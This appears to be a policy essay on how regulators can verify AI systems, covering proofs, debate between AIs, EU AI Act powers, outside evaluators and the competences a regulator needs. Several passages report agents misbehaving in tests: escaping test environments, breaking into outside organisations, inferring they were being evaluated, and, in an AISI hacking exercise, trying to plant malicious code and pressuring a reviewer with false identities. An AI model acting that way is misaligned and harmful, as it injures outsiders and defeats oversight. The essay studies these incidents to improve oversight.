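EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* notes that the guarantees apply to a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. If a real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof may not hold there. An application might also call a library in a way that the fuzz test never does, and a library can return a wrong answer without crashing. An inspector would therefore have to study each theorem's statement and the description of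 the machine, which the proof checker can't assess.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is safe

Unlike "the program finishes without crashing," the requirement "the agent doesn't mislead customers" has no exact meaning that a proof checker could use. Somebody would have to define misleading for every sentence the agent could write, and probably describe what each customer already believed. Even if a developer produced such a definition and proved that its agent satisfied it, the regulator would still have to decide whether the definition matched what the law means by misleading, and people would disagree about this, much as they do now.

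Narrower properties can be defined exactly and still be very hard to prove. Programmers divide software into parts with particular jobs, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. A network's weights come from training and have no such planned division.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-neuron networks in 2017, and some tools can now handle image classifiers with millions of weights. These tools typically prove that the answer for one picture won't change if somebody alters its pixels by less than a set amount. The guarantee covers only that picture and close variants of it, and a car's camera will rarely record exactly the pictures that the engineers chose.

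Proving a model's overall accuracy is harder. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. They had trained each one only to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a model on every possible input proves how often it is right, which works for a few small numbers but would be infeasible for conversations. Shorter proofs required understanding how the network computes its answer, and they generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the model had.

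Part of the gap came from small errors that the researchers couldn't explain. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of each error, and these allowances add up across the network. In a model with billions of weights, they could easily make a guarantee too weak to be useful. Gross and Agrawal later worked on Anthropic's software proofs, where the programs have the structure that networks lack.

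An AI can already help prove that the software around a model enforces its limits. For example, if an agent can make payments only through a program designed to refuse anything above 10,000 euros, a proof can show that the program never sends a larger payment, whatever the agent writes. A regulator could then rely on this program even if its code were too long or complex for the regulator's staff to read. The proof would not show whether a 9,000-euro invoice was genuine.

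### Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

For questions that have no formal proof, some researchers hope to use a second AI as an opponent. *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs defend different answers to a question and take turns criticising each other. A person who knows less than either AI picks the winner, which training then rewards. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

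Suppose one AI argues that an agent's 10,000 transcripts contain no faults, and a second AI is rewarded for finding one. If the second AI points to transcript 6,214, the judge has to read only that transcript. If it can't point to any, the judge has some evidence that there are no faults, because a capable opponent had an incentive to find one. A regulator would not have this evidence if a single auditor reported no faults. The strength of the evidence depends on how many faults the second AI would have found, which the regulator can estimate by planting some.

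Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a comparison from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking one written argument, and problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger, by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. For example, a written proof that White can always win a board game may have to cover an astronomical number of replies by Black. In a debate, one debater picks the reply it considers strongest for Black, the other answers for White, and the judge follows a single game to the end.

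Real debaters aren't perfect, so the method has to be tested in practice. In the original paper's experiment, a simple classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two competing programs chose them.

Experiments with human judges and written passages have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one short argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people who could read a story, with judges who couldn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

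Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that neither debater could fake.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in the same year, including mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate therefore looks more promising when a regulator's staff have no time to read the logs than when they couldn't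 understand them.

A debate can also fail when the honest side cannot find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. The dishonest side presents a long chain of plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The dishonest side wins if the judge accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, but rejecting all such arguments would also defeat long ones that are correct.

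In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate to deal with this. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other states how likely each is to be true instead of locating the error. They proved that an honest AI can win without much more computing power than its opponent if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody has established how many arguments in a real audit would meet that condition.

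Debate also does not protect against a fault that neither debater recognises or that both deliberately omit, because the judge then hears no objection.

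## How far regulators now depend on developers and outside evaluators

A regulator needs access to the system, staff who can run the tests, and computers to rerun a scenario or plant faults. It usually has to get some of these from somebody else. The European Union has given its regulator broad powers over general-purpose models, but the regulator has barely begun to use them. Government testers in Britain and the United States are experienced but cannot make a developer cooperate.

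### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to compel them, in stages.

The European Commission can request documents and information from a developer under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, according to the Commission's published text. *Article 92*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw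 or recall the model.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission can ask for all the access a developer's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can also inspect and change the model's state during an interaction. On paper, this is the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors.

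The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection, which matters because its tests may run on the developer's computers. The three million tests needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would take almost five weeks at one request per second, but a little over eight hours at 100 per second.

The rules let the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging of what evaluators do. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions and train the next version to pass the test.

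In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. But developers don't need its approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice the problem first.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exemption became important after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations, in both cases during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports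 that, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

### Requests for information, but no known evaluation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Boursorama reports in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) that they went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

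In September, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned recalling models as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had already judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

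The Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December, the Commission had not evaluated either company's models under Article 92. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The spokesperson was referring only to these two companies, but no evaluation of any other developer's model is publicly known.

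Four months is not long, and it makes sense to ask for documents before testing a model. The Act requires this order when the question is whether a developer has complied. But as a result, the Commission's knowledge of these models still comes largely from the companies that made them. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about how much computing power a developer used or how a model did in its tests.

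### Thirty-six people and six contracts

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the same unit has to read the replies from dozens of companies, each person would have about one company's replies to read before anyone tests a model.

The AI Office is contracting out much of the rest of the work. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides it into six contracts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. For each risk, contractors help work out how the harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. They also build tests and supply services such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The sixth contract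 covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

The whole tender was worth €9.08 million, or about €1.5 million per contract on average, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The fine in the earlier example would be about a hundred times that total. The EU's regulator can therefore impose very large fines but has a fairly small budget for checking whether they are deserved.

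The tests will be private to the Commission, so developers shouldn't be able to train their models on them. But Technopolis Group, a consultancy that won the contract covering harm to society, says that it and its partners will develop both the risk models and the tests. The Commission makes the final decision, but defining the risk scenarios gives contractors a lot of influence over which faults anyone looks for.

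The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can have outside experts carry out a whole evaluation. It may choose them from a standing list or from the Act's scientific panel.

### Institutes that test without a regulator's powers

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test models that developers agree to share. They are not regulators, and they cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release. If AISI finds a serious fault, it can tell the developer, ministers or the public, but the developer decides whether to fix it.

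Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. AISI had been the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI had been the US AI Safety Institute. Neither change gave them any power to compel developers.

Voluntary access can still be extensive. AISI has tested models with some of their safety filters disabled and has run sabotage tests with Petri that reproduced conditions inside Anthropic. A developer may also speak more openly to a body that can't fine it. But a developer can refuse the next request if it expects an embarrassing result, and developers with poor safety practices have the most reason to refuse.

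Even AISI has bought some of its tests from outside. According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site, the institute needed external evaluations of dangerous capabilities to "massively increase" the number in its suite. A £2.3 million contract covered running the fund for these evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025.

Australia has proposed making evaluations mandatory. Developers could then no longer refuse them, but the government would still need someone able to carry them out.

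### California's trust in developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, leaves developers of the most advanced models to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose those practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, explains that the law relies on companies to manage the risks because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

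SB 53 doesn't require developers to allow outside testing of their models. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly blatant violations. This seems right for claims about a model's behaviour. Any official can see that a developer hasn't published a safety plan, but an official who can't run a sabotage test has to take the developer's word that its model passed.

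The experts whose 2025 report shaped the law had wanted more from it, and called third-party risk assessments "essential", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). They also proposed safe harbours for evaluators, similar to the legal protection given to people who test computer security. These would stop a developer from suing an evaluator who breaks the developer's terms of use in good faith, but would not require the developer to grant more access than ordinary customers have.

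The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. If few of them are good enough, a power to verify companies' claims will have little effect.

### Taking part in a test without controlling it

Governments can also share the work. An international network of government AI institutes has jointly tested models three times since 2024. An Oxford-led study, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), examined how much control each participant had.

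The study covers four topics. *Power* concerns who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs (infrastructure authority). *Access* concerns the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources and how long it can use them. *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the system. *Independence* is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, repeat the work and publish the results without anyone else's approval.

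Adan and colleagues then coded each of the ten institutes' recorded role in the three exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests covering several languages and hacking in February 2025, and tests of agents in July 2025. In the table, "1 of 2" means one of the two exercises in which the institute had a recorded role.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
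| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew, but it did not gain control over either. In the second exercise, its staff labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and with its own scoring instructions.

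In the third exercise, the judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge. For most kinds of risk, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could recognise a wrong score in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the judge that produced it. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

Neither income nor developers' restrictions fully explain who ran the models. Canada, a high-income country, also has no recorded runs. The pilot used an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the language tests in the second exercise used two more open models, so no company had to grant access. In those language tests, institutes that ran no models depended on other governments.

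In the third exercise, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed, which Adan and colleagues call execution without design. The AI Office therefore has staff who can run such tests, and the contracts it has since put out should give it tests of its own. But if contractors write those tests, the AI Office's staff will still need to understand them well enough to change them.

The study describes its limits. It relies on published reports, which may cover the leaders' work more fully than that of others, so "none recorded" doesn't prove that an institute ran no tests. Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. The study's definition of independence also includes being able to run and repeat tests, so institutes without computers naturally score low on it.

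Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects, including Kenya's two contributions to the joint tests. Only two of the 12 were highly independent, and in both, African researchers controlled the design and resources. One of these, a South African study of tweets in five languages, had no outside funding and ran on university computers and paid cloud services. Another project, in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, needed only one ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals therefore lacked expertise and authority more than hardware. Testing a leading general-purpose model costs far more, but a regulator checking a hiring tool could probably afford the computers.

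### The dispute over private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR have some of the skills governments lack. The main objection to relying on them is that they work on terms set by the companies they examine. Even METR could not stop Anthropic from redacting evidence or dropping a planned check.

Smaller evaluators have less bargaining power. Adan and colleagues looked at company programmes that give researchers free or cheap access to models and computers. None offered long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones published its rules on what researchers may publish. An evaluator that must soon reapply has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company never threatens to cut it off.

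Funding can also be less direct. African researchers used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of their co-authors worked for OpenAI. The researchers designed the test and published it independently, so these ties don't show that the results were wrong, but they make it harder for outsiders to rule out influence.

People also move between these organisations. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Some of this movement is inevitable in a field with few experts, and the state gained an expert from it too. But people who train together and hope to work for the same employers may come to share a view of which risks matter. If everyone is looking for sabotage by advanced models, fewer people will check how those models treat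 job applicants.

The Commission's rules address some of these ties. Before it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria. These rules do little about a shared outlook, and applying them strictly could exclude many of the most experienced people, because they gained that experience by working with developers.

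A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much evaluators also depend on a developer's employees. The company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

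The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can breach a reasonable policy while talking to an evaluator about safety. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees elsewhere may become more cautious and tell evaluators less in interviews. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that lets employees contact a regulator without going through their employer.

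Another disagreement is over who should be allowed to act as an evaluator. That same month, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

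Licensing evaluators would let the government set standards for competence and independence, and remove those who fell short. Without licensing, a developer that can choose its evaluator may pick the most lenient one. US listed companies also choose their audit firms, but those firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work.

Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a slow or expensive licensing process could leave even fewer. An agency with little testing experience would also struggle to judge whether an applicant was competent. Regulators might do better to start by requiring evaluators to publish who pays them, what access they had and what the developer made them leave out.

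### What outside evaluators offer

Governments rely on private evaluators partly because they have trouble hiring qualified researchers themselves. A leading developer can offer a researcher far more than a civil service pay scale allows, along with more computing power and earlier access to new models. A nonprofit or specialist firm may not match that pay either, but it can usually set salaries more freely than a ministry.

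Outside evaluators can also start sooner. METR's small team assessed Anthropic's research in under three months. A public body that had to advertise posts or run a tender might take longer than that just to begin work, and by then the developer may have released another model.

An evaluator that works with several developers can learn from one company's mistakes what to look for at the next, and it can also specialise. A regulator might need an expert on nuclear weapons for a few weeks a year and an expert on online manipulation for a few more, so employing both permanently would make little sense. The AI Office similarly uses separate contracts for different risks.

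An evaluator that depends on a developer can still criticise it. After METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, the company still gave it access for the longer assessment. This is a weak guarantee, because another company could respond to criticism by ending the relationship.

Public bodies also have conflicts of interest. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or uses their models, may not welcome bad news about either. Outside evaluators whose contracts allow it can publish findings that ministers would prefer to keep quiet.

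The EU's rules could keep these advantages while reducing the developer's control. When the Commission appoints outside experts for an evaluation, it can order the developer to give access, set the deadline and fine the company if it refuses. The experts would not have to bargain for access or worry that the developer might withdraw it halfway through.

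## What a regulator must be able to do itself

Even when the Commission appoints independent experts, its own staff must decide whether the experts' work is good enough to act on. Safety regulators call an organisation that can do this an "intelligent customer". Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, expects a power station that hires contractors to employ people who know what work the station needs and can tell whether the contractors did it properly.

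It is sensible for a hospital to pay a laboratory to test its water for bacteria, as long as someone at the hospital would notice if the laboratory had sampled only the taps nearest the boiler. If nobody would notice, the hospital can't judge the tests it buys.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements, regulators may take outside advice, but they remain responsible for their decisions and need enough competence of their own to make them.

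### Two regulators that lost the ability to judge

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, had long let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. That year, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

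In October 2019, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS, or been involved enough, to assess independently whether Boeing's safety work on it was adequate. The FAA had the legal power to refuse a certificate, but its engineers couldn't question a change they hadn't heard about. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds, although one of its own pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test. Investigators for a House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result, though some of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew about it.

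Delegation can work. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transport secretary judged the FAA's delegation system effective, and the FAA could hardly employ an expert on every part of every aircraft. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until the FAA itself had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

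Financial regulators lost their judgement in a different way. From the 1970s, they increasingly wrote rules that used ratings from a few private agencies to decide how safe a bond was. Under US rules from 2001, a bank had to hold $8 of capital against $100 of ordinary business loans, but only $1.60 against $100 of mortgage securities with one of the two highest ratings (100 × 8% × 20%). A mistake in the ratings therefore reduced the safety margin of every bank that held those securities.

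The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 the agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given this rating that year.

By then, regulators had no measure of their own for how risky such a security was. In July 2010, Congress ordered every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and replace them with another standard. Bank regulators adopted a formula for these securities whose inputs include the share of the underlying loans that are seriously overdue. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references in 2023. If an AI regulator wrote a particular checker's score into its rules, it might find the score just as hard to remove.

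An AI regulator needs eight abilities to avoid ending up like these regulators. Each prevents a particular failure, and an outsider can test whether the regulator has it.

### Setting the question and designing the sample

The regulator has to decide for itself what question the assessment must answer and how much risk is acceptable, because a developer or contractor may choose the risks that its own methods handle best. An outsider can ask for a record of when officials wrote down the failure rate that would make them refuse approval, and why they chose that figure. If they did so after seeing the results, they may have fitted the standard to the system. Officials who rely on contractors to describe the risks should also be able to name a risk that they added or rejected themselves.

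The regulator also has to design its own samples and keep its tests secret. Otherwise a developer can withhold unfavorable records, or train a model on the test cases until the model passes them.

Suppose a regulator has tested a model on the same 300 cases for a year and suspects they have leaked. Its staff write 300 new cases of the same kind and difficulty. The model fails one of the old cases and 15 of the new ones. If nothing had leaked, each of the 16 failures would have been equally likely to come from either set. The chance of at most one coming from the old set would be (1 + 16)/2¹⁶, or about one in 3,900. Staff who can't write a comparable second set can't run this check, so asking them to write one is a good test of whether they can design samples.

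An agent may also find out more about a test than the evaluator intended. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had run in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, and pieced together when the institute had done some of its research. AISI says the agent also inferred that it was being evaluated, partly from information it had about the institute's work. A regulator therefore has to check what its file names, accounts and network settings reveal, as well as who has read the questions.

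### Reading transcripts and measuring the checker

Staff who can't read raw transcripts have to accept the checker's account of them. In AISI's sabotage tests, such staff would have mistaken false alarms for sabotage.

To test this competence, an outsider could give several staff the same 100 transcripts, ten of them with known faults, and hide the checker's labels. The outsider would then count the faults that each reader finds and the sound transcripts that each wrongly flags. These counts are a better measure than overall agreement between readers, because two people who each flagged ten transcripts at random would agree on about 82 of the 100 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82) but would each find only one of the ten faults on average.

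The regulator also has to measure the checker's own miss and false-alarm rates. This is easy to neglect, because people can find a tool useful for years without counting what it misses. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how six of Britain's largest audit firms certify automated tools, which include AI and more ordinary data analysis. It found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", as Scottish Financial News reports in *FRC: Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight*. The firms had mainly tracked how much their staff used the tools.

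Heavy use of a tool may mean that it finds more errors, or only that it saves time. These firms are large, experienced and inspected by a regulator, and they still hadn't measured which was true. A new AI regulator could easily make the same mistake.

A regulator with this competence can state the checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate for each main kind of fault, along with the number of planted faults used in the test and the version of the checker. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the two rates together or not at all, because a checker that flags everything never misses a fault. The regulator has to measure both rates again whenever the supplier updates the model.

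### Replacing the checker

The supplier of a regulator's AI checker can withdraw it, raise its price, or change it so that it misses more faults. The regulator may also discover that the checker is closely related to the system under review. A regulator with no alternative must then stop work or carry on with a checker it has reason to distrust.

A yearly drill would show whether the regulator could switch AI checkers. Staff could take a finished assessment, give the same transcripts to a checker built on another company's model, and record how long the switch took and whether their conclusion changed. People can confirm any new faults the second checker reports by reading the transcripts. Agreement between the two checkers is weaker evidence, since Kohli's panel showed that models from different companies share many errors. For some checks, such as finding duplicate invoice numbers, an ordinary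 program can replace the AI checker.

Staff also need to know exactly which checker they used. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose recording the rules and safeguards actually loaded when it ran, because a package can silently load fewer rules than its name and version suggest.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in their decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule an agency was applying, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Under this proposal, a court could ask whether an agency had properly tested any AI it used to check other AI systems. US federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, though most do not involve this kind of checking.

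### Running tests safely

When a regulator runs tests on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them, and the regulator has to trust that it is testing the same model the public will use. With its own computers, the regulator can repeat a test without asking anyone and decide how much computing power to use. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. A regulator that relied on a small grant of free credits might therefore conclude that an agent couldn't do something dangerous when it had only run out of computing power.

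A regulator can run the checker, the storage and the simulated software around the agent on its own machines, and connect to the model remotely. It can do this even if a developer won't hand over the model's weights, and it then doesn't have to protect those weights from thieves. It should be able to demonstrate this competence by repeating an earlier assessment with no help from the developer beyond the remote connection.

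A regulator that runs its own tests also has to contain them. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

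The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs without that mistake.

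AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, nine weeks after the incident. A regulator with a legal deadline might have had to decide without the paused tests.

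In a later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents can do, giving them short-lived credentials and testing emergency shutdown procedures.

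A regulator can rehearse detecting and stopping forbidden network contact without a dangerous model. It can place a harmless program in the test environment that tries to contact a forbidden address that the regulator controls, and time how long the staff on duty take to notice and stop it. AISI took about three days to notice and one hour to stop the runs.

### Securing the records

If an operator can delete an embarrassing line from a log without leaving a trace, even a careful reader may reach the wrong conclusion. The regulator will also struggle to answer a developer who claims that someone tampered with the evidence.

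A standard remedy uses a hash function H, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. For each new record rᵢ, the software calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

so each fingerprint depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it. If someone changes a single character in record 5, h₅ changes, and so does every later fingerprint. The regulator deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body each evening. Anyone can later recalculate the chain from the stored records and compare the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose arranging the fingerprints in a tree, so that an inspector can verify one record without recalculating all the others.

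Simpler checks can miss a lot. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring company that recorded 298 web pages whose content had changed between visits. Of these, 294 had stayed exactly the same length, so a check on file size would have missed nearly every change.

A fingerprint can't show that a record was true or complete when it was created, so staff should note what they left out, which cases each observation came from and whether it finished. An outsider could test the fingerprinting by changing one character in a copy of an old log and asking staff to identify the altered record.

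### Refusing approval

A regulator may do all this well and still approve a system without enough evidence, because rejecting it is expensive and unpopular. The House investigation of the 737 MAX described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a named person sign the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it. An outsider can ask who that person is, whether a minister or manager can overrule them, and when they last refused or delayed approval because evidence was missing. A regulator that has never refused approval isn't necessarily weak, since developers may withdraw poor applications first, but it should then be able to point to examples of withdrawn applications.

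A regulator can also obtain evidence by threatening to refuse approval, as regulators did with Volkswagen's diesels. This is harder where developers can release a model without approval, as in the EU. The Commission would have to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already in use, which is difficult to justify when the problem is missing evidence rather than proven harm.

### What other organisations can do

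The regulator's staff don't have to do all of this work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who carries out audits in nine regulated industries. Public bodies did more of the work in areas such as nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checking was costly and involved sensitive information, and a few large companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more in areas such as radio devices and company accounts, where there were many products or companies to check and the risks were better understood.

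For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's internals or involve sensitive information. Private auditors could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests, with a public body overseeing them.

The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. Aviation is a good reason for caution, because public bodies are heavily involved there and the FAA still couldn't judge MCAS.

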